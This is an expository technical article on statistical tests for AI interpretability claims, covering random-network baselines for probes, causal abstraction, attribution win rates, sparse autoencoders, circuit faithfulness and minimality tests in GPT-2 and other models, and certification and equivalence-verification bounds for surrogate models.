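In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for AI. If a method also finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, the explanation can't be due to anything the network learned.

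The test runs the method once on the trained network and once on each of B random networks with the same architecture:

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the Type I error rate at or below α for any number of random networks B. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Someone who tests 12 layers and corrects the threshold to 0.05/12 needs at least 239 random networks.

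The paper tries the test on three kinds of probe, with B = 100:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
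| Coordinates of places, from Pythia-160m | Far better even before the first layer | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

Random networks do well because they still give different words different activations. A probe can learn from labelled examples which activations go with praise or with nouns, even if the network has learned nothing. The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy was not evidence of anything BERT had learned. BERT may still have information about sentiment, and the later layers did show an upward trend relative to the random networks.

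The experiment on places randomized only the layers and kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word as input to the network). These embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers kept it higher. The comparison therefore measures what the layers add to the embeddings. Randomizing the embeddings too would have tested whether training added anything at all.

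Some studies use random networks without calculating a p-value. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of human brain activity, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing the trained models with these measures how much training improves the prediction of brain activity beyond what the architecture, tokenization and fitted readout provide.

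This test can give a surrogate with no errors a p-value of 1. Suppose the bank's f is a neural network, and a tester fits a three-rule list to each of 100 random networks of the same design. A random network may well give every applicant the same decision, in which case "decline everyone" is a perfect surrogate for it. If all 100 networks are like this, even a g that equals f on every possible application only ties with them, so the p-value is 101/101. A better score would be the surrogate's improvement over the best constant answer, since that improvement is zero for all 100 random networks.

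### Explanations that fit any network

High scores on random networks can also mean that the class of explanations is flexible enough to fit anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen with causal abstraction, where each step of a simple algorithm has to correspond to some part of the network. Individual neurons seldom correspond to a step, so researchers train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the value of the step. They test the map like this:

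1. Run the network on two inputs and apply the map to the activations from both runs.
2. Copy the numbers for the step from one run into the other.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm gives when its own step is changed in the same way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct outputs. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. One of these assumptions is that every layer keeps the information needed to tell different inputs apart. Two incompatible algorithms can therefore fit the same network perfectly.

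The proof shows only that such a map exists, and finding it might require perfect knowledge of the network. But in experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained maps that came close. The task was to read a sentence about two people and name the one who receives something. With a complex enough map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised Pythia models almost perfectly, although these models couldn't do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

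If random networks also score close to 100%, a score of 100% on the trained network is no evidence that it uses the algorithm. Testing on new inputs exposed part of this problem, because the maps failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in their training data.

More restricted explanations do much better on this check. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, describes tests of a linear map on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* reports these accuracies:

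| Network | What the map had to fit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The proposed algorithm | 0.95 |
| Random | The proposed algorithm | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Trained | The proposed algorithm with shuffled answers | 0.51 |
| Trained | Random variables | 0.50 |

The post doesn't calculate a p-value, but the gap is large. It also notes that the wrong algorithms were obviously wrong, and that a plausible but false one would be a harder test.

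Surrogates vary in the same way. A list of three rules can't fit most models, so a close match is informative. A table that stores f's decision for every application tested so far would match f perfectly on those applications, whatever model f was, and only tests on new applications would show that the table contained no other information about f.

### Random words as rivals

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use random rivals to test explanations that pick out the words that mattered most to a language model's answer. For each text, the procedure is:

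1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts.
2. Measure how much of the model's original score remains, on a scale where an empty text gets 0 and the full text gets 1.
3. Do the same for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
4. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

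In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and an empty text gets 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so the explanation retains (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. It beats 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. If other tokens replace the removed words, it retains only 39% and the win rate falls to 68%.

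Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, which is much more lenient than a significance test on a single text. In such a test, 46 wins out of 50 give a p-value of (1 + 4)/51, or 0.098, and it takes 49 wins to get below 0.05. An average over hundreds of texts can show that a 60% win rate isn't luck, but an explanation with that rate still fails to beat random words 40% of the time.

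The experiments covered seven language models on four English tasks, using importance scores based on either attention weights or gradients. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanations did worse than random words. Most of these 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest importance to function words at the start of a sentence.

The results also depended on how words were removed. Switching from deletion to replacement moved 5 of the 28 attention-based results across the 55% threshold for positive evidence. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty, who set the 55% threshold, recommend reporting both versions and treating a gap between them as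 uncertainty about the explanation.

For BERT, they also report the percentage of individual texts with a significant result, which is 0% in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and method. This may reflect the number of random sets more than the explanations. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. After their correction for testing 500 texts at once, no text can count as significant unless at least 50 do.

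### What fidelity scores miss

The best argument for this null is that a score can look excellent when random explanations do just as well. Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with ERASER, an older benchmark that has no random baseline. One of ERASER's measures is comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the supposedly important material. In 120 comparisons involving the written reasoning of large language models, the two methods disagreed 53 times, and in 49 of those cases only ERASER gave a positive verdict. For one Llama model that sorted news by topic, the ERASER score was 0.96, but the explanation beat only 36% of random selections. Removing almost anything from the reasoning damaged the output, so a large drop was no sign of a good explanation. (The exact number of disagreements depends on the cut-offs, which were 0.5 for ERASER and 55% for the win rate.)

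Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same weakness in several scores. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each direction stands for one concept. On artificial data with known directions, three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions.

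For real language models nobody knows the true directions, so they built rivals in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These rivals scored almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
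| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest baselines, however, were only partly random. Their directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from where they started, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6. The results are therefore better evidence that the scores poorly distinguish a well-trained dictionary from a barely trained one than that training achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

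*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far for faulty interpretability methods, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies introduced case by case. This is its response to researchers who would rather fix each faulty method than add a statistical test. It responds similarly to those who judge an explanation by its usefulness, arguing that a random explanation might do equally well on their benchmark. But it also calls beating a random network "a low bar".

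A random reference is most useful when a score, such as ERASER's 0.96, means little by itself. A disagreement rate already has a plain meaning, so for the bank's list it is enough to check that "approve everyone" and "decline everyone" do clearly worse, and then test d against a margin.

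## Tests on circuits in language models

Many interpretability researchers think a language model does each task mainly with a small part of its network, called a circuit. A circuit can run on its own, so it is a surrogate for the full model on that task, though it is much harder to read than a list of rules. Shi and colleagues designed five tests for circuits and applied them to six published ones. In three of the tests, H0 is that the circuit has a property its discoverers wanted. In the other two, H0 is that it doesn't stand out from random circuits.

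### Running a circuit on its own

Shi and colleagues treat a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge means that one node's output feeds into another node. A circuit keeps some edges and drops the rest, but a node that loses an edge still needs a value in place of the missing input. Activation patching supplies one. For a model that has to name a later year, it works like this:

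1. Take a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should continue with a number above 73.
2. Change 1973 to 1901, run the full model on the changed prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but feed in the saved activation at every edge outside the circuit.
4. Score the output.

The saved activations carry the topic and the grammar but not the number 73, so that number can affect the output only through the circuit. To knock out a circuit, the tester instead feeds saved activations into the edges inside the circuit and lets the rest of the network (the complement) run normally. A simpler method, zero ablation, replaces every missing activation with 0.

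The surrogate g therefore consists of the edges plus a rule for filling the gaps, and changing the rule changes the function. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports results under several rules because the choice can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

These are the six circuits:

| Circuit | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R | Reverse a short sequence | Compiled from a program |
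| Tracr-P | Give the proportion of x's so far | Compiled from a program |
| Induction | Continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text | Small two-layer model |
| IOI (indirect object identification) | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small |
| Greater-than | Name a later year | GPT-2 small |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in a Python docstring | Small four-layer model |

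The Tracr compiler turned two short programs into networks, so the correct circuits for those tasks are known. Researchers had already found the other four circuits in trained models.

### The equivalence test

Each task has a score s for how well an output does on an input. In the IOI task, a sentence about Mary and John ends with John giving something to somebody, and the answer is "Mary". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Let Δ be the circuit's score minus the full model's score on the same input. The null hypothesis is

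H0: | Pr(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < ε, with ε = 0.1

Under H0, the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The test statistic t is the distance between 1/2 and the observed share of wins. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the true share were 60%, the upper limit under H0. Rejecting H0 counts against the circuit, so a good circuit is one for which the tester retains H0.

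The circuit did better than the model on 3% of inputs for induction, 24% for IOI, 7% for greater-than and 10% for Docstring. Shi and colleagues rejected H0 for all four tasks. The circuits usually did worse than the models, but these percentages don't measure by how much.

This test ignores the size of the difference between the two scores, so a circuit can pass even if it behaves very differently from the model, and a near-perfect match can fail. Suppose the full model scores 3 on every IOI prompt, which means it always picks the right name. A circuit that scores 13 on half the prompts and −7 on the other half picks the wrong name half the time, but it satisfies H0 because it scores higher than the model on exactly 50% of prompts. A circuit that scores 2.999 on every prompt always picks the same name as the model, yet it fails the test because it never scores higher.

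An exact copy also fails if the tester applies the formula as written. Its Δ is 0 on every input, so Pr(Δ > 0) is 0, which is 0.5 away from 1/2. With no wins in n inputs, the p-value is 0.6^n + 0.4^n. Seven inputs are enough to reject an exact copy, with a p-value of 0.030.

This situation arose with the two Tracr circuits, which perform identically to the full models. Shi and colleagues write that the null hypothesis is true for these circuits but that the sign test can't be applied. They are right that the functions are equal, but their formula for H0 is false in this case. Their results table lists both circuits as passing, based on how the circuits were built rather than on a test.

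The usual sign test discards ties, which would leave no data for an exact copy. Counting each tie as half a win would let the exact copy pass, but the circuit that always scores 2.999 would still fail, and the one that is wrong half the time would still pass.

The data for Tracr-R also show the danger of a null that the tester wants to retain. The data are the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. With six inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.6^6 + 0.4^6, or about 0.051, so even the worst circuit would pass at the 0.05 level.

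### Independence and minimality

The independence test checks whether the rest of the network, called the complement, can still do part of the task after the tester knocks out the circuit. The null hypothesis (H0) is that the complement's score is statistically independent of the full model's score. The tester measures the dependence between the two scores with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect nonlinear relationships, then shuffles one set of scores many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. Rejecting H0 suggests that the circuit is missing something relevant, so the tester again wants to retain H0.

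The minimality test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and measure the average absolute change in score.
2. Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change in the same way. Do this 1,000 or 10,000 times.
3. Find the share of these random edges that matter less than the circuit's own edge.
4. Repeat for the other edges, dividing α by the number of edges tested.

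For each edge in the circuit, H0 is that over 90% of the random edges matter less. Rejecting H0 means that the edge is unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail. The tester therefore wants to retain H0 for every edge.

| Circuit | Equivalence: share of wins | Independence: p-value | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R and Tracr-P | Not tested, listed as passing | 1.000, passes | Passes |
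| Induction | 3%, fails | 0.669, passes | Passes |
| IOI | 24%, fails | 0.01, fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | 7%, fails | 0.000, fails | Fails |
| Docstring | 10%, fails | 0.01, fails | Reports conflict |

In their discussion of limitations, Shi and colleagues say that the desired result of the equivalence and independence tests is to retain H0, and that they did not study either test's Type II error. This weakens the passes, because a failure to reject H0 leaves the question unresolved, as *Classification testing* (2026), a paper on statistical practice in the social sciences, also points out. The failures are not weakened, since they rest on rejections.

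The induction circuit passed the independence test, but its data came from only 40 passages of text, which may be too few to reveal a weak dependence. Its measured dependence was 0.001, the same to three decimals as for IOI and Docstring, which both failed.

In a model that makes no errors, any circuit would also pass automatically, even one that did nothing. The Tracr score measures how far an output is from the correct answer, so such a model scores 0 on every input, and a constant score is independent of everything.

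Sampling error is a smaller problem in the minimality test. With 1,000 random edges and a circuit of 100 edges, the tester rejects H0 for any edge that beats fewer than roughly 870 of the random ones, close to the 900 that H0 requires. The test depends more on the assumption that the random paths are useless and comparable with the circuit's own edges. In the Docstring model, removing a random edge changed almost nothing, so an edge with a very small effect could still count as necessary.

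Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit without making it less faithful, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect. Faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, partly because some of its attention heads make the right answer less likely.

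Testing edges one at a time can mislead when heads push in opposite directions. If one edge adds 1 to the score and another subtracts 1, removing either changes the score, so both look necessary, but removing both changes nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore distinguishes several kinds of minimality. In a quasi-minimal circuit, at least one component is indispensable. In a locally minimal circuit, no component can be removed on its own. Cardinal minimality, the strongest kind, requires that no smaller circuit would work.

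*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, which makes it practical to test every subset of a circuit's edges. The paper does this for the 19 circuits that were small enough, testing 5,952 subsets in all. A circuit in GPT-2 small with hundreds of edges has far too many subsets to test this way.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites Shi and colleagues but defines minimality without a statistical test, requiring only that removing any component make the circuit less faithful. An edge with a minuscule effect meets this condition, and a useless edge may meet it because of measurement noise. The comparison with random edges was meant to keep such edges from passing.

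### Two inconsistencies in the published results

The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 contains two apparent errors, both about these three tests.

In the main results table, a tick must mean that the null was retained and a cross that it was rejected, although the caption states the reverse. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, while the greater-than circuit has a cross with a p-value of 0.000. In an appendix, retaining H0 also counts as passing. Under the caption's definition, the Tracr circuits, which are correct by construction, would have failed every test.

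Shi and colleagues also report conflicting results for the Docstring circuit. In the table and main text, they report that it passes the minimality test. In the appendix, they report that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of Docstring's edges differ significantly from the random ones. Since a single unnecessary edge is enough to fail, these accounts can't both be right. The appendix is more credible because it describes the individual edges, and if it is correct, induction is the only circuit from a trained model that passes. But the main text also discusses Docstring as a minimal circuit, so the conflict is not just a misprint in the table.

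Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can attach corrections and replications to published interpretability papers. Such comments are now scattered across forums, social media and private messages. Mistakes like these two are easy to correct once someone points them out where readers will look.

### Comparisons with random circuits

The researchers who discovered the IOI circuit reported a faithfulness score of 0.2, but it was hard to know whether that was good. Shi and colleagues therefore added two tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Here faithfulness is the average distance between the circuit's score and the model's score, so lower is better and errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

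In the sufficiency test, H0 is that the circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. The tester now wants to reject H0. With 100 random circuits, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them, since 95 would give a p-value of 0.058.

Larger random circuits make the test harder to pass, partly because they are more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit, and a random circuit that contains it should do about as well. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. The Induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. These results are stronger than beating random circuits of the same size, but they are compatible with the failures on equivalence.

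In the partial necessity test, H0 is that, at most 90% of the time, knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. The tester wants to reject this too. Shi and colleagues rejected H0 for all four discovered circuits when they drew the random circuits from the complement, and for all but Docstring when they drew them from the whole model.

Surprisingly, for IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This is probably because the network gives its normal output for the changed prompt when every activation comes from that prompt, whereas knocking out only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

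Later studies often make similar comparisons without the formal test. *CircuitKIT* reports how many standard deviations a circuit's score lies from the average of random circuits of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent the difference between living and non-living things. It removes increasing numbers of the highest-ranked edges and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random edges. It also deletes the circuit and searches the remaining network for a backup, which would mean the circuit wasn't necessary. It finds no strong backup.

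Random circuits are arguably too weak a comparison, because the candidate circuit was selected as the best of many and they were not. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a null that accounts for this selection. The test swaps labels within matched pairs of examples, repeats the whole selection procedure, and checks whether the real result is unusual by comparison. The paper notes that this answers a different question from Shi and colleagues' tests, and that rejecting its null doesn't show that a circuit is minimal or unique.

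A more basic criticism is that faithfulness may not identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, found by the same method, in networks where a reference circuit is available. The more faithful of two circuits sometimes performed worse on new data. In one set of such cases, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. If faithfulness can rank two serious candidates in the wrong order, scoring higher than random circuits is weak evidence that a candidate is the right one.

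### The equivalence test with a difference as the null

The simplest repair to the equivalence test is to swap its hypotheses and keep the share of wins:

- H0: | Pr(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | ≥ 0.1
- HA: | Pr(Δ > 0) − 1/2 | < 0.1

A circuit then has to earn its pass. If it really wins on half of all inputs, it needs about 220 inputs for an 80% chance of passing at the 0.05 level. With six inputs it can't pass at all, whereas in the original version it couldn't fail. But the share of wins is still the wrong quantity, so the tester should also replace it with a distance:

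- H0: E| s(g(X)) − s(f(X)) | ≥ ε
- HA: E| s(g(X)) − s(f(X)) | < ε

This distance is one of the faithfulness measures that Shi and colleagues define, so the test requires no new kind of data. With a margin of 0.3 and plenty of prompts, the three imaginary IOI circuits get these verdicts:

| Circuit | Original test | Hypotheses swapped | Swapped, with a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the model | Fails | Fails | Passes |
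| Scores 0.001 lower on every prompt | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Scores 10 higher on half the prompts, 10 lower on the rest | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The number of prompts for 80% power is roughly

n = ( 2.49 × σ / (ε − true distance) )²

where σ is the standard deviation of the absolute differences. If the true distance is 0.2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, the tester needs about 155 prompts. If the true distance is 0.28, the number rises to nearly 3,900.

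If rare but large errors make the normal approximation behind this formula doubtful, the tester can count the prompts on which the scores differ by more than 0.3 and use an exact binomial test. If none of 59 random prompts shows such a difference, the tester can reject the hypothesis that these differences occur on at least 5% of prompts.

Even this test compares only scores. The IOI score involves only two names, so a circuit could match the model's score perfectly while giving its highest probability to some other word. A test of whether the circuit and the model are the same function should compare their probabilities for all possible next tokens, for example with KL divergence.

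Two papers from 2026 already treat a circuit as inadequate until the evidence shows otherwise. One of them, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), assumes that a circuit falls short of a required score and certifies it only when a lower confidence bound reaches that score. As in Richter and colleagues' betting test, the tester can stop at any time.

Asiaee applied this to indirect object identification (IOI) circuits in GPT-2 small. The score is the share of the model's logit difference recovered by copying the circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one.

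| Attention heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90 | Prompts to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

These results look much better than the IOI circuit's 24% in the equivalence test, but the two needn't conflict. A circuit that recovers 97% of the model's logit difference on every prompt never exceeds it, so its share of wins is 0. Asiaee's score counts anything above full recovery as 1, so a circuit that doubled the model's logit difference would also score 1. A high score therefore shows that a circuit is good enough at the task, which is weaker than showing that it is close to the model.

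The certificate also applies to only one kind of intervention. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between images in both the full and the reduced network. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the full one 99.0% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

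In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify claims that some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer. They run a model on one prompt, replace the chosen heads' outputs with those from a second prompt, and count a success if the model switches to the second prompt's answer. The claim is true if some set's success rate exceeds a threshold, such as 90%.

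They registered 223 such claims about seven language models, along with the predicted number of interventions needed to test each one, and certified 220. Certifying a claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it.

The usual practice is to estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and treat the estimates as exact. In tests of this practice on GPT-2 models, He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, which made the claim false. The estimates supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The certificates never supported it in 3,600 attempts, although the method allows an error rate of 5%.

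He and colleagues also reverse the burden of proof for minimality. To certify that no smaller set is enough, they must show that every smaller set falls below the threshold. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits met, which gave the exact size of the smallest set. Among three Qwen models that recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, the smallest model needed three heads, the middle one two and the largest three.

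## Choosing the inputs, and proving equality without sampling

A result from random queries applies only to P, the distribution they were drawn from. Suppose the bank's list is wrong about every applicant with income in a foreign currency and right about everyone else. These applicants make up 0.1% of applications, so d is 0.1%. In the binomial test with 1,000 queries and a 1% margin, the list passes with probability 0.996. About 37% of samples of that size contain no foreign-currency applicant at all. By the 3/d rule of thumb, the tester needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

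The test correctly concludes that d is below 1%. But the list disagrees with the black box on every foreign-currency applicant, and at 20,000 applications a year it is wrong about 20 people. Drawing more queries from P would only confirm that d is small.

The verdict also stops applying when P changes. If the bank opens a branch near a border and the share of foreign-currency applicants rises from 0.1% to 5%, d rises from 0.1% to 5% too, even though f and g have not changed. If a new distribution Q makes no application more than c times as likely as it was under P, the disagreement rate under Q is at most c times the rate under P. Here c is 50, so the bound is 50 × 0.1% = 5%.

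### Subgroups, new distributions and counterexamples

One remedy is to test each subgroup separately. The tester draws queries from subgroup s, whose disagreement rate is d_s, and the null hypothesis becomes d_s ≥ ε. The list then fails on the first foreign-currency applicant.

Running several tests raises the chance that a bad list passes at least one of them. Suppose the bank tests ten subgroups with 299 queries each, and d_s is exactly 1% in all of them. Each subgroup has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, so the chance that at least one passes wrongly is 40%. Dividing α by ten brings that chance back to 5%, but each subgroup then needs 528 agreements in a row instead of 299.

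The bank can skip this correction if it only wants to claim that the list is good in all ten subgroups. H0 is then that d_s ≥ ε in at least one of them. The bank wrongly accepts the list only if the list passes in a subgroup where d_s ≥ ε, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the list to pass all ten tests lowers the power. A list with d_s = 0.1% everywhere passes one test of 299 queries with probability 0.74, but all ten with probability 0.05. With 1,000 queries per subgroup and up to four disagreements allowed in each, it passes all ten with probability 0.96.

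Subgroup tests only help with subgroups that somebody thought of. They also don't specify how much weight each subgroup should get. A tester can set the weights by replacing P with another distribution Q. The null hypothesis is then that the disagreement rate under Q is at least ε. If the tester can make up applications, they can draw them from Q and use the same binomial test as before.

A tester who has only old records from P has to weight each disagreement by Q(x)/P(x), so the binomial formula no longer applies. Suppose Q raises the share of foreign-currency applicants from 0.1% to 10%. Each disagreement on one of them gets a weight of 100, but a sample of 1,000 records contains only one such applicant on average. The estimated disagreement rate is 0 if the sample has none, 10% if it has one and 20% if it has two, so the estimate is nearly useless.

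Instead of sampling at random, the tester can also search for a counterexample. The null hypothesis is then that f and g agree on every possible input. For a short rule list, an efficient search keeps the three facts in the list fixed and varies all the others. The list's decision can't change, so if f's decision does, the list must disagree with f on one of the two applications.

A counterexample shows that f and g are not equal on all inputs, but it gives no estimate of d, because even forty counterexamples might all come from 0.1% of applicants. A search that finds no counterexamples is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how likely it was to miss a disagreement. For numerical outputs, the largest gap the search finds is a lower bound on the maximum distance between f and g.

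### Queries that helped to build the surrogate

The binomial test's p-value formula, (1 − ε)^n when there are no disagreements, requires g to be fixed before the queries are drawn. Suppose instead that an algorithm tries 1,000 lists, each with d = 1%, on the same 299 applications and keeps the best one. Each list has a 5% chance of matching f on all 299, so about 50 should do so by luck. The algorithm will probably return one of these, and the formula will give it a p-value of 0.05.

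The simplest solution is to draw fresh queries once g is final. The ordinary formula then applies, and 299 agreements are again enough. If the bank changes the list after seeing the results, it needs another fresh set, because it used those results to build the new list.

The other solution is a bound that covers every surrogate the algorithm could have returned. Let N be the number of surrogates in the class:

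1. Call a surrogate bad if its disagreement rate is above ε. A bad surrogate matches f on all n queries with probability at most (1 − ε)^n.
2. The probability that any bad surrogate in the class does so is at most N × (1 − ε)^n.
3. This is at most α if n ≥ ( ln N + ln(1/α) ) / ε.

Suppose the bank's form has 30 facts and an algorithm considers ten cut-offs for each. With two directions for the comparison and two possible decisions, there are 1,200 possible rules and about 3.5 billion lists of three rules with a default decision. The natural logarithm of N is about 22, so with ε = 1% and α = 0.05 the bank needs 2,496 queries, about eight times as many as a fresh test needs. Any list in the class that matches f on all of them can pass, however the algorithm found it. Because it requires so many queries, the bound is mainly useful when nobody can collect new data. If the surrogates have coefficients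 that can take any value, N is infinite and the tester needs another measure of how flexible the class is.

A surrogate seldom matches all the queries that helped to build it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* therefore gives a sample size that allows k disagreements. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that d is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. The formula, which also requires n ≥ k/ε, is

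n ≥ (1/ε) × [ ln( N(k + 1)ε^(1 − k) / α ) + k ] + k

It is unreliable for the smallest values of k. With k = 0 it reduces to ln(Nε/α)/ε, which is less than the standard bound above. For the bank's lists it gives 2,036 queries instead of 2,496. For a class of only two lists, with the same ε and α, it gives a negative number, as if the bank could tell a good list from a bad one without any data. The proof relies on ε being at least as large as ε^j for every j from 0 to k, which is false for j = 0. It is safer to look for the smallest n that satisfies

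N × Pr( k or fewer disagreements in n queries when d = ε ) ≤ α

using exact binomial probabilities. With the paper's own count of possible trees, the sample sizes in its case study meet this condition too.

In the case study, the researchers looked for gender bias in four language models from the BERT family. Each model fills in the first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the extracted tree predicts whether that word is "he" or "she". The researchers set ε at 0.2 and α at 0.1. They needed between 124 and 546 queries, depending on the size of the tree and on k. The trees' predictions differed from the models' outputs on fewer than 20% of these queries. The most common rule in the trees was that a nurse is "she".

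A margin of 20% is very wide for an explanation, and it was also unnecessary. The template allows five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations, which makes only 360 possible sentences, and some of the samples were larger than that. Running each model once on every sentence would have given the exact disagreement rate of every tree.

### Checking every input

After such a complete check, the tester knows exactly where f and g disagree and can calculate d for any distribution, so the tester doesn't need a null hypothesis, a margin or α. The check requires f to be deterministic and to have few enough possible inputs to check them all. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations, which is feasible for a fast model, but sixty have about a billion times as many.

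If the tester can see inside the model, one calculation can sometimes cover many inputs. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees. Each tree compares facts with fixed cut-offs, so all inputs between the same cut-offs get the same output. If f and g together use nine cut-offs on each of three facts, the inputs fall into 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, and one query per cell is enough to determine whether f and g are equal. With 17 facts there are 10^17 cells, too many to query one by one.

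No shortcut works well in every case. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, proved that checking whether a single decision tree equals a tree ensemble is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". A simple construction shows the connection:

1. For each of m clauses, make a small tree that approves if the clause is true and declines otherwise.
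2. Add m − 1 trees that always decline, and let the majority decide.
3. The ensemble approves an input only if all m clauses are true for it.

The surrogate "decline everyone" therefore equals this ensemble exactly when no choice of values satisfies all the clauses. A method that could check any surrogate in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP.

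Equivalence is also hard to prove for neural networks. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, deciding whether two networks differ by at least ε on some input is NP-complete. Proving that they never do is therefore coNP-complete. A single input is enough to confirm a difference, but no similarly short proof is known to exist for every pair of networks that differ by less than ε everywhere.

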